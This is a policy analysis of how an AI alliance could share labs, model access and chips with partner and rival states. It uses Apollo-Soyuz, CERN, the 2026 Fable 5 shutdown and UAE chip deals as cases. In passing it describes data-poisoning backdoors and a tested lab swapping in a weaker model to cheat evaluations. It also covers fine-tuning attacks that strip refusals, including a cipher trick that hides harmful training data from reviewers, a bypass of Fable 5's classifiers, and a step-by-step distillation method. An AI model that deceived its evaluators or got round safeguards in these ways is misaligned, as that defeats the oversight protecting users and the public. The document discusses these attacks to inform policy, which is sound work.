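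Contributions in kind are also riskier for AI than for fusion. Engineers can measure a magnet before they install it. But a member that contributes training data could plant examples that make the finished model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and testers who don't know the phrase may never detect the problem.

### A shared docking ring

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Engineers from the two countries had designed a docking ring together, but each side built its own version. The American ring had hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviet one an electromechanical system, and the two rings only had to match where they touched. The Apollo crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while the Soyuz crew breathed something close to ordinary air, so NASA also built an airlock to connect the two spacecraft.

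The engineers had to exchange details of latches, forces, air pressures and radio frequencies, but not of rockets or guidance. For safety, the Soviet Union had to be more open than it was used to. It had to explain to NASA how three cosmonauts had died aboard Soyuz 11 in 1971, because American astronauts were about to enter the same type of craft.

The International Space Station extended the method to a permanent structure. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to states such as Iran. Under the 1998 agreement, the partners exchange the data they need to connect their modules and run them safely. A partner can mark sensitive design data so that the others may use it only for the station.

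Keeping systems separate on the International Space Station limited leakage, but it didn't stop the United States from depending on Russia. Between the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA could send astronauts to the station only on Russian rockets. Congress had already loosened a law in 2005 that restricted payments to Russia's space agency because of Russian dealings with Iran, since it had little choice if it wanted Americans on the station.

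A shared format for testing AI models would be a fairly close equivalent of the docking ring. Two laboratories could agree on how to send a test to each other's model and receive a score, while each kept its model on its own computers. This would suit an alliance and China, which could cooperate on testing without either side seeing the other's weights or training methods. The laboratory being tested could still cheat by running the test on a less dangerous model in place of the real one.

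### American limits on science with China

China has no part in the International Space Station. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a provision in NASA's annual funding law, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will include no Chinese official known to be directly involved in human-rights violations. An alliance would also need to consider both technology leakage and a state's conduct at home.

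China has since built its own space station and kept it permanently crewed from 2022. It had planned a station since 1992, so the Wolf Amendment didn't cause this. But the amendment does mean NASA knows less about the Chinese programme than it would as a partner, and has no influence over it.

The amendment doesn't ban multilateral projects or contact with individuals, although officials have sometimes applied it as if it did. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center turned Chinese nationals away from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf himself said the law didn't require the ban, and NASA lifted the ban. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese nationals with valid American visas from its buildings and networks.

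The science agreement that the United States and China signed in 1979 was more selective. It helped government agencies cooperate on subjects such as influenza, earthquakes and air quality. In one joint study, researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious birth defects. The agreement lapsed in August 2024 while the two governments were renegotiating it. That December they renewed it for five years, but only for basic research between government agencies. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and adds rules on researchers' safety, access to data and ending the agreement if one side breaks it.

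Excluding AI altogether is simpler than deciding which parts of it are safe, but it would also exclude work on incident reports and verification that both countries could share with little risk. Limiting cooperation to basic research wouldn't be a good substitute, because some basic research, such as a paper on why some models learn faster than others, could save a rival a great deal of compute.

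### Why physics could be open

Particle physics suits open cooperation because its discoveries have had little military use. CERN's founders chose it over reactor research partly for that reason. Visiting physicists also can't take the Large Hadron Collider with them, so they need continued access to CERN to keep using it. CERN can also publish its measurements without any company losing money.

Frontier AI differs in all these respects. Its computing hardware stays in one place, like CERN's collider, but the weights it produces fit on a portable drive and can be useful to an army the same day. Frazier doubts that an AI laboratory could copy CERN's ban on commercial and military aims, because governments may not contribute enough money and expertise to a project with such a narrow purpose. CERN's members also had a clearer shared idea of what they wanted to find out. Frazier prefers a panel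 that periodically reviews the evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a panel could include China without giving it a model.

Chatham House also warns that a laboratory testing other people's models would depend on companies for access. Some tests might require a copy of the model, which could then spread before anyone had checked that it was safe. If the laboratory built its own frontier models, it would no longer depend on the companies, but it would hold something much more valuable to thieves.

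The case for secrecy is stronger for a laboratory with the alliance's newest models and training methods than for last year's model, because the methods also help a rival build the next model. If open-weight models are only months behind, guarding last year's model protects very little.

### What the laboratory proposals allow

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published two reports on a European "CERN for AI". The earlier one, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes about 3,000 staff, a budget of €30–35 billion over three years and two security tiers. Most research would be in the lower tier, open to outside partners. The upper tier would hold models that had passed a danger threshold, some defensive programmes and a unit to assess AI risks. New members could enter the lower tier easily, but to enter the upper tier they would have to meet strict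 cybersecurity standards and perhaps standards on the rule of law and freedoms.

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turn this into membership rules. The founders would be the EU countries, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would pay less and get cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. A member that shared technology without permission could lose its vote, its access or, ultimately, its membership.

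The plan is vague about democracy. It suggests that entry criteria "could potentially" cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members, but it doesn't say whether an autocracy could be a partial member. A founding list based on EU membership would also have given a vote and access to the most sensitive models to Hungary, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy when the plan appeared.

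*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led proposal, recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute that can't keep up with the frontier alone. Participants would range from founding members to research partners, and members would share research findings and jointly developed trade secrets. The Blueprint often mentions democratic values but sets no rule on non-democracies. Its definition of a bridge power depends only on capabilities, so the UAE could plausibly qualify.

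The founders' need for money would make this gap matter. Neither plan lists the United States as a founder, and by the Blueprint's figures, the other G7 countries together have about 7% as much AI compute as the United States. The founders would find it hard to refuse a Gulf state offering tens of billions of dollars. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with each member's contribution, and Petropoulos and colleagues would partly weight votes by investment. Under such rules, a rich autocracy could buy a large share of the licensing rights, access and votes unless the founders capped what non-democratic states can get for their money.

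### A laboratory in three layers

Two tiers are probably too few for an alliance that deals with both partner and rival states. With only two, the UAE would be treated like either China or Canada. The table sets out a three-tier version.

| Layer | Work | Who enters | What leaves | Main ways it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | Verification methods, incident formats, studies of small models | Scientists from any state, including China, after ordinary checks | Everything, by publication | A harmless-looking result turns out to be sensitive |
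| Members' research | Medical, scientific and language applications, built on models that run elsewhere | Staff from full members and from partner states such as Singapore and the UAE | Finished applications, and findings after review | Visitors' knowledge, shared drafts, distillation |
| Restricted core | Frontier training runs, weights, training methods, tests for dangerous abilities | Vetted staff whom the laboratory employs directly | Answers over a network, test scores, reviewed papers | Theft or coercion through staff, hacking, reports to governments |

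Sorting projects into layers would require the same topic-by-topic review as sharing research with a rival. The boundary around the core should work like the docking ring. A researcher in Singapore could send in a medical test for a model and get back its score, and a team in the core could release a finding once a reviewer from outside the team had approved it. Weights and training code would never leave the core. The middle layer should also exclude tools for identifying or tracking people, since the UAE could use them against its critics even if nothing leaked.

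Staff are the hardest part to control. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of passing on something important. If all 3,000 staff in the European plan had access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If each person in a core of 100 had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Replacing five of them with people ten times as likely to leak would raise it to about 14%, while expanding the core to 500 people as trusted as the original 100 would raise it to 39%. The size of the core may therefore matter more than its members' nationalities. But these figures hold only if leaks are independent, and if the five are citizens of the same state, its government could pressure all of them.

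The laboratory could make core staff wait a year before working for anyone outside the member states. A year is longer than most recent estimates of the lead in any particular capability, although a good training method might stay valuable for longer. The wait would also be hard to enforce, because a court in Amsterdam can stop someone from joining a company in Paris but not one in Shenzhen.

A joint laboratory would need stronger security against outsiders than the European plan first provides. Juijn and colleagues use a scale from the American think tank RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 should stop the standard operations of the best state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations. Juijn and colleagues would start the upper tier at levels 3 to 4 and perhaps move to level 5 later. But a laboratory with an alliance's best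 models would surely be a top priority for Chinese intelligence from the day it opened.

Information could also leak through the laboratory's board. Under the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, government representatives would receive quarterly reports and approve major decisions on building and releasing models. To do that, they would almost certainly have to learn what the newest models can do. A partner state should therefore sit on a separate council that supervises only the programmes it takes part in, even if it contributes a lot of money.

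### Admitting scientists instead of states

An alliance can also admit a state's scientists without admitting the state. CERN does this with Russians who work for institutes elsewhere. The state gets no vote, no reports and no right to choose who goes. The laboratory can judge each person separately and end a contract without a two-thirds vote of member governments.

However, admitting individuals gives the alliance nothing to bargain with. Losing some of its best researchers to Geneva won't persuade a government to accept limits on its AI work, and the government may well resent their departure. It can also keep its researchers at home, as Kovalchuk tried to do. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. If the alliance wants money, data or promises from a state, it has to deal with the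 state or its institutions.

Institutional membership also makes the institution responsible for the visitors it sends. If a visitor from a national laboratory copies files, the alliance can suspend the whole laboratory, which gives its managers a reason to choose visitors carefully. But the managers may be choosing them on behalf of an intelligence service. Suspension also punishes people who did nothing wrong, such as CERN's doctoral students.

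The laboratory could reasonably admit partner states as institutional members of the middle layer and scientists from rival states as individuals in the open layer. Nationality alone is a poor test for admission to the core, as it would be for deciding who may use a model. It would exclude a Chinese-born engineer who has lived in Toronto for 20 years and admit a Canadian with large debts. Vetters would do better to ask who pays the applicant, whether close relatives live where a hostile government can threaten them, and whether the applicant has promised to go back. Many Chinese government scholarships, for example, require the student to return to China for two years. A student with that obligation could work in the open layer, which contains nothing secret, and apply for the core after meeting it.

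## Letting a state use models without holding them

A joint laboratory's core would answer queries over a network, and an alliance could offer the same service to a state whose scientists it would never admit. Hundreds of millions of people already use frontier models this way. This is probably the best form of access for most purposes, but users can extract more from a model than one might expect, and suppliers often don't know who the users are.

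### Six forms of access

The table ranks the main forms by how much the user can take away.

| Form of access | What can leak | What the provider sees | Whether the provider can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Only what the authors chose to print | Almost nothing | No |
| Supervised queries | Answers that a reviewer has approved | Every request, before the model's answer goes out | Yes, one request at a time |
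| Ordinary remote use | Any answer, and enough answers to train another model | Requests and answers, but often not who is behind them | Yes, within hours |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | The same, from a model that may have lost its refusals | Requests, answers and the customer's training examples | Yes, including the altered model |
| Sealed copy on the user's premises | The same, plus the weights if someone breaks the seal | Little or nothing | Only if the copy needs regular permission to run |
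| Weights | Everything | Nothing | No |

With supervised queries, the supplier's staff read each request or run the work themselves, and release the answer if it is harmless. This is slow and expensive, so it suits a few hundred important questions better than routine use in a country's schools.

In ordinary remote use, the supplier relies on its records to see how its model is used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to find and stop misuse of Fable 5. That may be too short to detect misuse spread over a longer period, and a ministry that sends in tax records would still worry about the company keeping them for that long.

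In fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and the supplier trains a private version of its model on them. A hospital could teach the model its own report format this way. The weights stay with the supplier, but the customer can undo the safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspecting the examples doesn't fully solve this. Danny Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could teach GPT-4 a cipher and then train it on harmful answers written in the cipher, which looked like nonsense to a reviewer. An alliance should therefore offer fine-tuning only on models whose use it could tolerate even if they refused nothing.

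A sealed copy of the model runs on a machine in the recipient's country, but the weights stay encrypted except inside the processor. The processor receives the key only after a check confirms that it is running approved software. The recipient's data never leaves the recipient's building, which a health ministry or an army would value. Google has sold its Gemini models in roughly this form since 2025, and an early customer was the Singaporean agency that develops technology for the police.

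A sealed copy is vulnerable because the recipient has the machine for as long as it likes. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, extracted the keys that protect such systems. A government could afford a much better device. If the machine has no outside connection, the supplier also cannot see whether a hospital or a secret police force is using it, so even a seal that reduces the risk of a leak does not reduce the risk of repression.

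### How distillation works

Ordinary remote use leaks mainly through distillation. A developer that wants to copy an ability from a stronger model takes about five steps:

1. The developer picks an ability that its own model lacks, such as repairing large programs, and prepares thousands of tasks that need it. The stronger model can write many of these.
2. It sends the tasks to the stronger model through many accounts and saves the answers. It also tries to get the reasoning behind them, because a worked solution teaches more than a final answer.
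3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to imitate the remaining answers.
5. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

In the fourth step, the computer adjusts the weights to make the stronger model's answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If *x* is the task and *y*ₜ is the token in position *t* of the answer, training minimises

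−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the developer's own model gives to that token. The developer needs only text for this, so it never has to break into anything.

Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that this can take little data. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming.

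### What a campaign costs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) but not their length or cost. Suppose that an average exchange has 2,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output. The prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one exchange would cost

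(2,000 × $8 + 3,000 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.136

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | $20,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 17 billion | $460,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion | $1.8 million |

The companies used earlier models with different prices, so these figures show what repeating the campaigns would cost now. Programming tasks can also be much longer. With 30,000 tokens in and 5,000 out, MiniMax's bill would be $5.7 million, but resellers charge far less than the official price. A large company or a state could easily afford it on any of these assumptions.

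Limits on each account wouldn't help much either. The three campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account, or fewer than eight a day over three months. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

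A government with permission to use a model would be harder to catch distilling it, because its legitimate traffic would be so large. If 2,000 hospital doctors each made 40 requests a day for 250 days, they would produce 20 million exchanges a year, more than all three campaigns combined. A volume cap high enough for the doctors would also leave room for distillation. A narrower service would be safer, because an assistant's answers to medical questions would be of little use to a company trying to train a better coding model.

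### The September advisory and China's answer

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' central claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

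SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. They call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. They also accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the traffic went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. The agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government ordered the distillation.

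They also advise American companies to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that some innocent customers will get worse answers and never find out. An alliance should promise not to do this to governments it has agreed to serve. A health ministry that learned of this could not trust any answer afterwards. Openly cutting off a suspect would be safer for patients.

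China had already given its main reply in July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese spokesperson said the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that month, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is standard, but that defence doesn't address the American complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

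### How much distillation explains

The Reuters investigation quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on its competitors, attributes their progress "in significant part" to distillation.

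The timing of Kimi K3 suggests that distilling the newest American models cannot explain everything. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That gave Moonshot about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers and use them, which is enough for some extra training at the end but hardly enough to build a frontier model. The Ministry of Commerce cites the short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against the accusation. This argument is fair for Fable 5 but weaker for the older models that the agencies also list.

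DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 65 billion estimated for MiniMax would be 0.4% of that. This is further evidence that distillation probably supplies little of what a model knows, though it can do a lot to improve how the model reasons and carries out long tasks. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese companies could do.

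In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a slightly different account. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones. If the match is partly superficial, Chinese models should do worse on unfamiliar tests, as DeepSeek V4 did. But preparing a model for the public tests would produce the same pattern.

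For most abilities, then, distillation gives the rival what it would have had anyway, some months sooner. Distillation is more worrying when the user is an army. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents. The review found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so a ban by country evidently did not keep these researchers out.

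### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cyber defence programme. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the programme's membership at about 200 firms.

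Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Their findings reached the US government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, lost access too.

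The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later reported that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the order denied British testers a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

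On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved.

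The Commerce Department lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search its models for security problems and repair them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious use it found. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

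The episode showed that a supplier can end remote access for the whole world in an evening. That helps an alliance enforce conditions, but it also makes the offer less attractive. Any government thinking of running its hospitals on an American model now knows that it could lose the model over a dispute it had no part in.

### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department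 require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not seem to justify a rule that covers every Canadian programmer.

Treating remote use as an export was new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if the foreigner doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

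Distillation is the best argument for the department's position. If a user can copy a model's abilities by asking enough questions, then giving access is similar to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, the one computers run, as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the controlled item is a dangerous answer, such as working attack code. That theory would suit an alliance better, since it could restrict those answers and leave the rest of the service alone.

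No court has decided whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The department could therefore try the same thing again, and an alliance shouldn't build a scheme that depends on American law allowing it.

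### Screening by nationality, organisation or use

Nationality is a poor way to screen users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people open accounts with an email address, can easily disguise their location, and can forward answers to anyone. Checking passports would solve only some of this, and would keep out Legion's Canadians while letting in an American who resells model access to Moonshot.

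Lutnick's second letter screened by organisation. This suits dealings with states, since a hospital or a ministry can sign a contract, connect from known machines and answer for its staff. A supplier that admits everyone except a list of banned companies has to recognise each of them in disguise, and three laboratories used fake accounts to get past Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies. Admitting only approved organisations is much easier to enforce, though the supplier must still watch for an approved user passing answers on.

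Screening by use means examining the requests themselves. It works fairly well for hacking, because a request to break into a network is usually recognizable. Even so, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Repression is harder to spot. A request to sort 10,000 messages by topic could come from a library or a secret police force, and the supplier can tell which only if it knows the customer.

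An alliance could therefore sell access to ordinary models widely and screen how they are used. It could offer restricted models, or any service that handles citizens' messages, only to named organisations, and also check their requests.

### Restricted models for foreign governments

A few foreign governments have had access to models that the public cannot use. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide European partners with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version reserved for vetted cyber defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Mythos, while no EU government or company seemed to. The British were testing Mythos for dangers and the Europeans wanted a model to protect their networks, so neither arrangement amounted to permission for general use.

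Access to Mythos has widened slowly since the June shutdown. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners. The British institute has since published comparisons with Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the newer Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

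These are weak precedents for a non-democratic state because Britain is a close ally of the United States and the EU has unusual bargaining power. Tech Brew notes that the EU's AI Act would let it demand access to the riskiest models starting in August and fine companies up to 3% of their global revenue. The UAE has no comparable market that it could threaten to close to AI companies.

If the UAE gave up its own hacking models, the alliance could protect Emirati hospitals and banks through supervised queries. The supplier's staff would run a restricted model on Emirati software and report the flaws, so the UAE would get the repairs without getting a tool it could use to attack others.

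The reports would need careful handling, because an Emirati bank uses many of the same products as everyone else. A government could use an unrepaired flaw in a common phone to put spyware on a critic's phone, as someone tried to do to Ahmed Mansoor. The product's maker should therefore get the report first, and the bank should get the repair. The UAE would probably refuse to let foreigners examine its intelligence agencies' software, but the alliance has little reason to protect that software.

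## Letting a state buy or host AI chips

A state that queries a model over a network depends on the supplier for every answer. A state with its own AI chips can run any model whose weights it can get, including Chinese open-weight models, and no supplier sees the requests. It also keeps the chips if it falls out with the supplier.

A state can also host chips without owning them, by providing land, electricity and permits for a data centre that a foreign company such as Microsoft owns and runs. The company decides who uses the chips, as long as the host government respects its property rights. The United States has agreed to both arrangements in the UAE and has loosened its terms there in several steps since 2024.

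### Replacing Huawei with Microsoft

G42, the main Emirati AI company, used to work closely with Huawei. The UAE's national security adviser oversees the company, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake, that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and that G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", on which the governments only advised.

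Under its deal with Microsoft, G42 would stop using Huawei's telecommunications equipment, let Microsoft audit how it used technology, and ask permission before sharing that technology with others, according to CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*, which cites the *New York Times*. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei* quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, as saying of G42's work with Huawei that "we have an interest in changing that picture".

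This was a good first condition because an auditor can check whether a Huawei router is still installed much more easily than whether engineers still talk to their old colleagues in Shenzhen. But Microsoft was a poor choice as the only auditor, since it owned part of the company it was auditing and would lose business by reporting a serious breach.

The first large chip shipments went to Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) describes further licences, which the Trump administration granted that September under "stringent" safeguards.

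### From 35,000 chips to a gigawatt

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. It included a 1-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The White House said that in return the UAE would invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) also lists energy, chip factories and critical minerals among the Emirati investments.

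The first big licences for Gulf-owned chips came on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip. That many GB300s are worth about $1 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder.

The licences were small next to the plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so G42 could buy

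35,000 ÷ 500,000 = 7%

of what one such site would hold, or 1.4% of the whole cluster. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as its licence covered.

Starting with a small shipment is sensible because the supplier can watch what happens to the chips before sending more. But the Commerce Department did not publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached. The Middle East Institute wants them published so that investors can plan. Publication would also let other members of an alliance judge whether G42 had met them. Less than eight months later, the United States dropped the licence requirement for G42. In the rule, it praised the UAE's export controls in general but didn't discuss what G42 had done with its first chips.

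### How the July 2026 rule works

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026. According to its text in the Federal Register, it takes the UAE off two American lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles, and puts it in A:5, the group with the widest exemptions. But AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations. Access to a second exemption, Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military and dual-use goods, depends on the same list.

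| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No |
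| All other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless approved | No, unless approved |

A company that wants to join the list applies to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. G42 could register a holding company in Delaware, move its headquarters, or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Registering a holding company might change nothing of substance, while selling a majority of the shares would take control away from Abu Dhabi. An alliance that copied this condition would have to specify who appoints the directors, who controls access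 to the data centre, and which country's courts have authority over the company.

The answer matters beyond the UAE, because Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

### What the United States gets in return

Washington's first stated reason for the rule is the UAE's alignment with the United States. The rule cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the operation as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. This help against Iran is weaker evidence than G42's break with Huawei that access to American technology can change a partner's behaviour, because it came before the rule. The UAE also fears Iran for its own reasons and would probably have helped anyway. Because the rule rewards past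 conduct, it requires little of the UAE's future foreign policy.

According to the rule, Emirati direct investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion. Most of it must have causes other than chips, and the share due to chips is hard to determine. Revenue from chip sales is easier to estimate. At $1 billion for 35,000 chips, filling one gigawatt of capacity with them would bring American suppliers about $14 billion, and filling the whole cluster about $71 billion. In the other direction, Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE.

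Energy is probably the strongest reason to let a state buy or host AI chips. If American companies can't get enough electricity at home, a data centre in Abu Dhabi lets them run chips that would otherwise wait for a grid connection. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States has to expand abroad to stay ahead of China in total compute. That argument works best for chips that American companies own and use. Chips that G42 buys for Emirati customers add to the alliance's compute only if the UAE stays on its side.

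### What could go wrong

*Diversion.* Smugglers have used the UAE as a route to China before, but they would find it hard to empty a modern data centre unnoticed. GB300s come in racks of 72 that each weigh well over a tonne, so 35,000 chips fill nearly 500 racks. Renting out the chips is easier to hide, and *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports critics' worry that G42 could rent computing power to Beijing. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) quotes Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calling some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate". Core42 argues that the rule will improve security, but it is one of the companies that gain most from it.

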